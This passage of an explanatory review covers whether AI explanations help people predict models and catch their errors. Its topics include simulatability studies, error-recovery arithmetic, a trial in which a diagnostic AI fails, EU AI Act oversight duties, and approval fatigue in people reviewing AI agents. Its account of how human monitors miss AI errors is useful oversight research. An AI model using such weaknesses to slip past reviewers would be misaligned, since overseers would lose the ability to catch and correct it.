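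Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning texts instead of taking them at face value. The experiment supports that advice, but it measures something narrower than understanding how a model reached its answer. Removing one sentence may change what the model writes next without changing the total it reaches. A person who picked the sentence with the relevant number may therefore have followed the arithmetic and still failed the test. The experiment does not show that readers would fail to predict the final answer or notice an error in the calculation.

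### Feature lists and written reasons

Hong and Roth's second experiment compares two kinds of explanation. A feature list shows which parts of the input mattered, while a written rationale gives reasons in sentences. To make the comparison fair, Hong and Roth turned the feature lists into sentences too. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions, so the experiment did not test people.

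Three small language models answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, or stated that the passage contained no answer. GPT-5-mini was given the passage, the first question and a small model's answer to it, and predicted that model's answer to the second question. It made predictions with and without an explanation of the first answer.

To make the feature lists, a program altered parts of the passage and measured how much the small model's answer changed. It then inserted the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

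| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and its key word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential parts, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

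Neither kind of explanation was better overall. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but a quoted sentence helped much more than a justification written afterwards. Single words did not help without their context. The template sentences did much better than a language model's smoother rewording of them.

Most of the gain from step-by-step reasoning seems to come from information about the passage, as in the example about water quality. When Hong and Roth gave Llama 3's reasoning to GPT-5-mini and asked it to predict what the other two models would do, accuracy rose by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points when it was given those models' own reasoning. So for these models, only about two points of the gain depended on which model the reasoning came from.

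An explanation can improve predictions by practically revealing the model's answer. In one published example, GPT-5-mini had to predict how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it predicted that the model would give a date. After reading the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied the same information.

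Hong and Roth also trained small "student" models to imitate the answers, with and without the explanations. Step-by-step reasoning was again the only kind of explanation that consistently helped. The results for the quoted sentences did not match those from GPT-5-mini, so how explanations rank may depend on who or what uses them.

### Why language models are poor stand-ins for people

Replacing participants with a language model lets researchers compare many explanations quickly. But a language model's training often covers the subject so well that it can make predictions with little help from the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They had language models of up to 15 billion parameters predict the outputs of classifiers that sorted texts, such as film reviews by opinion or biographies by occupation.

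Poché and colleagues balanced the test cases between right and wrong outputs. A predictor that always gives the true answer should therefore score 50%. On several datasets, however, the language models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. They had seen no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. To reach 70%, a predictor that matches every correct output must also match a share $e$ of the errors:

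$$0.5 + 0.5e = 0.7$$

This gives $e = 0.4$. If the predictor misses some of the correct outputs, it has to match even more of the errors. Balancing does not remove the problem here because the predictor and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes, whereas the water-quality example assumed their mistakes were unrelated.

Explanations changed the scores only slightly. One method described the concept behind the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which even counted against that class. Another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". The language model scored 71.2% with either method on a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, although a person would surely find the second description more informative. Explicitly telling the language models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

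A common remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0" and the predictor has to work out what each class means from the examples and explanations. To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues made up an explanation that only links "Class 0" to the word "surgeon" and contains no information about how the classifier reaches its predictions. It scored higher than every genuine concept-based method they tested. When the names are hidden, an explanation can therefore score well just by revealing what the classes are.

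Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation as a comparison in all these tests. They also recommend using more of the classifier's errors, several different language models, and tasks that are new or hard enough that a language model can't solve them from memory. In their experiments, explanations helped most when the classifier had to separate similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, which supports using harder tasks. They did not test larger models or human participants, so their results don't show how far the scores are from human ones.

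Whether an explanation appears useful depends on both the task and the predictor. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models as predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, to test explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes. The original models' explanations did not help any of the predictors. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse. The paper contrasts this with a positive result from the same year by Mayne and colleagues, who used decisions about data in tables.

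Hong and Roth's experiment provides the most direct comparison with people, because volunteers and two language models made the same kind of predictions. Explanations raised the weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger one's by about 15, on average across three explained models. The volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, gained two points. Part of the difference may arise because the language models could apparently decline to guess and may have done so less often once they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

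A language model can still help discard explanations that contain no relevant information, but it cannot show that people will notice relevant information or draw the right conclusion from it. Tests with people are also not always expensive. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total before any fees, while the automated study by Poché and colleagues used 590 hours of computing on high-end H100 chips.

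### Is prediction the same as understanding?

Someone can predict what a model will do without knowing how it works. In the experiment with wavy lines, 23 participants scored at least 80% when shown fully correct explanations, but only 12 of them named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the coloured band intuitively, or they may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words.

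Conversely, at 85% correctness, nine of the 17 participants who named the right pattern scored below 80%. Some may have mentioned "peaks" without grasping the rule, and others may have known the rule but been unable to apply it when the band was in the wrong place. More generally, someone may understand a model without being able to predict its output. For example, an engineer may know exactly how a model adds up ten thousand weighted words but be unable to do the sum in her head.

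These are good reasons not to treat a prediction score as a complete measure of understanding, but weaker reasons to abandon the test. Predictions are easy to score because each one is right or wrong, and the obvious alternatives have problems too. People's ratings of their own understanding were often unrelated to what they could do. Written descriptions are difficult to judge, and the two people who coded the descriptions of the wavy lines initially disagreed about 27 of the 200.

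Baer and colleagues treat helping people predict a model's output as a minimum requirement for an explanation. If an explanation cannot help people predict a simple model under controlled conditions, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, provided people could reasonably have worked out the output. Counterfactual questions make a pass more meaningful because participants have to know what would change the output, not just what usually happens.

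How much prediction matters also depends on what people need the explanation for. A driver has to know whether a self-driving car is about to brake, and may not care how it calculates this. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, a method that explains a car's behaviour with easily understood concepts. Its explanations helped drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations. A developer who wants to repair the same car needs to know why it behaves as it does, so a good prediction score would not be enough.

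## Can people tell when a model's output is wrong?

Someone may correctly predict that a model will call the tap-water claim false and still not notice that the verdict is wrong. Noticing mistakes matters most when a person has to approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it. In their apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the model's weights were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who couldn't.

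### What a reviewer adds to an AI

Suppose an AI gives a verdict on every claim, and a person who has seen the verdict makes the final decision. The accuracy of this team depends on three numbers:

- $a$ is the share of cases the AI gets right.
- $u$ is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person rejects.
- $r$ is *error recovery*, the share of cases the AI gets wrong in which the person still answers correctly.

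The team is right when the person accepts a correct answer or recovers from a wrong one, so its accuracy is

$$a(1-u) + (1-a)r$$

If the AI is right about 80% of claims and the person rejects 5% of its correct verdicts, the team's accuracy is $0.76 + 0.2r$, where $r$ is the share of the AI's mistakes that the person corrects. A person who never catches a mistake lowers accuracy to 76%. The team only equals the AI if the person corrects 20% of its mistakes, and it reaches 84% if the person corrects 40%.

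Setting the team's accuracy equal to the AI's gives the error recovery at which the reviewer breaks even:

$$r = \frac{au}{1-a}$$

The more accurate the AI, the larger the share of its mistakes a person must catch to avoid lowering its accuracy. Someone who rejects 5% of correct answers must catch 7.5% of the mistakes if the AI is 60% accurate, 45% if it is 90% accurate and 95% if it is 95% accurate. Once the AI is right more than about 95.2% of the time, this person would lower its accuracy even if they caught every mistake.

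*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. On a yes/no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so people over-rely on a share $1-r$ of the AI's errors. With more options, a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another. Error recovery is hard to interpret without $u$, because someone who flips a coin on every yes/no question recovers from half of the AI's errors but also rejects half of its correct answers.

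### Do explanations expose mistakes?

A model's explanation could help people spot a wrong answer by exposing bad reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

In most earlier experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. On fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%, so leaving the people out would have worked better. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% on reviews and 65% on the LSAT, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They also paid workers judging reviews a bonus for exceeding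 90% accuracy, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer. On beer reviews, unaided people were 82% accurate, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate, better than either people or the AI alone. If they rejected 5% of the AI's correct answers, they must have corrected about 58% of its errors.

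Adding an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference to average accuracy on any of the three tasks. Average accuracy on beer reviews was 88%. But on both beer reviews and LSAT questions, participants who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its errors easy to see.

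Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. Participants then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and overall accuracy didn't rise significantly.

An explanation that merely persuades people lowers both $u$, the share of the AI's correct answers they reject, and $r$, the share of its mistakes they correct. If the AI is 80% accurate, lowering $u$ by one percentage point improves overall accuracy as much as raising $r$ by four, so a persuasive explanation can raise average accuracy while leaving more of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split among 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI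 was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered accuracy when it was wrong. Explanations that helped the average patient would therefore harm patients whose AI diagnosis was wrong.

A calibrated confidence score can help people decide which answers to trust, because it is lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw the AI's confidence relied more on its correct advice and less on its incorrect advice. Showing detailed reasoning had little effect on reliance.

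### A striking result that became weaker

A language model's fluent explanation might persuade people more than highlighted words do. In the first version of *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) claimed that such explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy.

In Cohen and colleagues' main experiment, 100 university students solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight pictures completes a pattern. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the AI gave each option. In a similar experiment, 80 students answered LSAT questions. The researchers chose difficult items so that the AI was right on six of every ten. The table gives the results for the groups whose error recovery was published.

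| Task and support | Accepted correct AI answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: stated probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

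The team-accuracy formula reproduces the last column. For puzzles with written explanations, $0.6 \times 0.842 + 0.4 \times 0.162$ is 0.57.

On puzzles, participants who saw probabilities recovered from AI errors in 30 of 80 cases, compared with 13 of 80 for those who saw written explanations. Each group had only 20 people, who saw four errors each. The paper's first version reported a highly significant difference in error recovery, but it gave the same test result for accuracy, which is a different measurement, so one of the two results was probably copied by mistake.

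In the 18 August 2026 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that the difference in error recovery across the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). If the kind of support made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large in about one in 18 experiments. The revised paper concludes that no single kind of support is best for every task.

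A smaller experiment in the same paper also did not show that explanations make people catch fewer of the AI's errors. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing a written or heatmap explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. On puzzles the AI got wrong, however, they were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation.

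The students' confidence in their own answers mattered more. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time if it was highest.

On the LSAT, written explanations worked best, and participants who read them exceeded the AI's 60% accuracy. One likely reason is that readers can check an explanation of a written argument against the text. If they read that an argument treats a correlation as a cause, they can reread the argument to see whether it does. Checking a written explanation of a visual pattern is harder because they have to turn the words back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT because the language model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

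The two experiments used different models, explanations and tasks, so they can't show which difference mattered. Other LSAT results are also less favourable. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which help from a language model raised people's accuracy by 10% but left it 4% below the model's own.

Earlier work gives some support to the idea that people check explanations when checking is easy. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 participants solve mazes with a simulated AI. According to SmarterArticles, overreliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were and on how much money was at stake. People who accept a wrong answer may therefore be saving effort rather than failing to understand the explanation.

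### Results across many experiments

Results vary so much between experiments that an average is useful. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$, with an uncertainty range from −0.39 to −0.07). If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy were 10 percentage points, a $g$ of −0.23 would be a loss of 2.3 points. The second comparison slightly understates how well teams did, because when people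 and AI are about equally good, chance partly determines which scores higher.

Results were worst when people chose between fixed options ($g = -0.27$). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did better than either did alone ($g = 0.19$). That gain could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but results were significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

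Teams did better than both partners when people alone were more accurate than the AI ($g = 0.46$), and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same AI accuracy and design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
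| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, nearly all of them absent from the 2024 review. By October 2026, the agents had included 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with the AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage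 of the agents' work, so individual figures may contain errors.

In this newer review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Those gains could come from people following a more accurate AI more often, so they don't show that people used the explanations to find mistakes. Teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned such parts in advance, so until recently researchers have mostly tested having a person approve or reject a complete answer.

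*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because participants rarely had a chance to learn. They typically judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review included groups that received this feedback.

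When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, explanations were associated with a loss when people got no feedback ($g = -0.31$) and a gain when they did ($g = 0.30$). The gain is based on only 24 comparisons, and its uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment gave feedback to only some of its participants, so other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Bansal's participants learned the right answer after every review, yet explanations improved their accuracy no more than confidence scores did.

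Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. Someone who approves a verdict on the tap-water claim may never learn whether it was right, and a doctor may not learn of a missed diagnosis until months later.

### When an AI gradually fails

In most of these experiments, the AI was equally reliable throughout. In practice, reviewers may also have to notice when a good system starts to fail, for instance because a microphone is damaged or the patients have changed. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). The 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

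The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Schlicker and colleagues set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called *cognitive forcing*, and could then change their own answer.

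Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Because the AI was always wrong in the last block, their error recovery there was also 58.3%. That is much higher than the 16.2% on the visual puzzles, but this task had only two options, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, and those who had seen the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The gap is less than two standard errors, so by itself it could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected benefit. Earlier research, including a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, had found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance.

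Participants who judged first were about equally accurate in all four blocks before they saw the AI's answers. They heard the same sounds and saw the same mismatched pictures for both their first and final judgments, so the mismatch alone is unlikely to explain their poor final answers. They must have given up correct answers because the AI disagreed. They also became less confident in their first judgments, although these had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

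Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. After the trial, 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did so when asked about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row.

The participants also did worse than a well-functioning AI did alone. In the first block they were 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers. To match its accuracy despite those rejections, they would have needed an error recovery of at least 86%.

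Human review can still be worthwhile as protection against AI failure. The AI alone would have scored 90% in the first block and 0% in the last, while people with the AI scored 81.5% and 58.3%. If all errors are equally serious and the AI always performs at one of these two levels, review improves average accuracy only if the AI is at the 0% level for more than about 13% of cases. A hospital that can detect such a failure another way would have less need for this protection.

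The trial was small, every participant went through the blocks in the same order, and few real systems fail this quickly or this completely. Doctors in a clinic would know more about the patient but have less time for each recording. A slower decline in the system's performance might also be harder to notice.

### What the law requires of overseers

Rules for AI often rely on people to catch its errors. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

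The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many medical devices and systems that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise the Act, overseers must be able to:

- watch for anomalies in how the system behaves
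- interpret its output
- stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong
- disregard, override or reverse its output, and intervene in its operation

*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that hospitals and other users of such systems also have duties under Article 26(2). They must appoint qualified overseers and give them the authority to act.

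These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

The Act sets no minimum for error recovery, so an organisation could appoint trained staff, give them an override button and warn them about automation bias without ever measuring how many errors they catch. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary in which van de Sande and colleagues name four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Participants in the heart-sound trial had the last three, since they could replay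 each recording as often as they liked and made the final decision. But their knowledge of the system was out of date, and in the last block they recovered, on average, from little more than half of its errors.

Ben Green had criticised such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

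The later evidence supports the core of Green's criticism, because reviewers regularly miss errors and can make a good system less accurate, but it does not show that human review is useless. If the law forbids an AI to decide by itself, the realistic alternative to human review may be a person working without AI, and both of Vaccaro's reviews found that people did better with AI than without it. But in the last three blocks of the heart-sound trial, participants with the AI did worse than participants had done before seeing its answers.

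Schlicker and colleagues propose sharing oversight. A doctor sees one patient at a time, while a hospital or developer can monitor thousands of cases. If a system that usually labels 20% of heart sounds abnormal suddenly labels 60% abnormal, an automatic check can raise an alarm before any one doctor has seen enough cases to become suspicious.

### Whether overseeing AI weakens people's skills

Reviewers may also get worse at catching and correcting errors over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make this argument about AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, such as searching files, running programs and changing data. An agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than a person can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

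People look for shortcuts when checking a model's output. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that its code was correct if it passed automated tests. These shortcuts save time but miss steps that were not in the plan and faults that the tests do not cover.

The more a system does, the less practice its overseers get at the work itself, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an *irony of automation* in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on people's reactions. If a tired user approves a bad action and that approval becomes training data, the next model may learn to repeat the action.

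This concern is more serious because the break-even point rises as the AI improves. If lack of practice also lowers the reviewer's actual error recovery over that time, the gap between the two widens faster.

How quickly such skills fade is uncertain. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from users' own reports or from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues pointed to a risk of *deskilling*, or loss of skill, among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, but it was observational and cannot rule out other changes at the same hospitals as the cause. A stronger test would measure people's error recovery before and after several months of overseeing agents.

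According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, people can in principle regain a lost skill simply by going back to the practice that AI displaced. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, so that they remain able to judge its work, and asking experts to explain their judgments in detail. Cognitive forcing, which has people judge first, takes extra time and did not improve accuracy in a trial by Schlicker and colleagues, but they point out that it could preserve diagnostic skills.

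Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make agents pause at important decisions and help users regain an overview. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice. These proposals follow from research on attention, but experiments would have to test whether they improve error recovery with today's agents.

### Measuring whether review works

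An organisation can directly measure how well its reviewers catch a model's errors. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's blog post about the heart-sound trial, proposes mixing known errors into the cases that reviewers see and counting how many they catch.

Planted errors make the measurement much faster. If an AI is 95% accurate, reviewers would have to check about 2,000 ordinary cases to encounter 100 errors, and somebody would then have to find the ones they missed. An organisation that plants 100 errors knows the right answers in advance. If the true error recovery rate is 50%, the measured rate will usually be within 10 points of that. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the organisation must remove any that reviewers miss before those errors can affect a patient or customer.

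The organisation also needs to measure how often reviewers reject correct answers. Suppose an AI is 90% accurate, and reviewers fix 30% of its errors but reject 5% of its correct answers. The team is right 88.5% of the time, so reviewing every case lowers accuracy. If reviewers rejected only 2% of correct answers, accuracy would rise to 91.2%. In this example, training people not to overrule the AI when it is right would be as important as training them to spot its mistakes.

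Another option is the confidence rule, under which people judge only the cases where the AI is unsure. Cohen and colleagues applied this rule to answers they had already collected on the visual puzzles. The AI's answer stood whenever its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the participant decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same participants decided every puzzle. The gain still needs to be confirmed with new participants.
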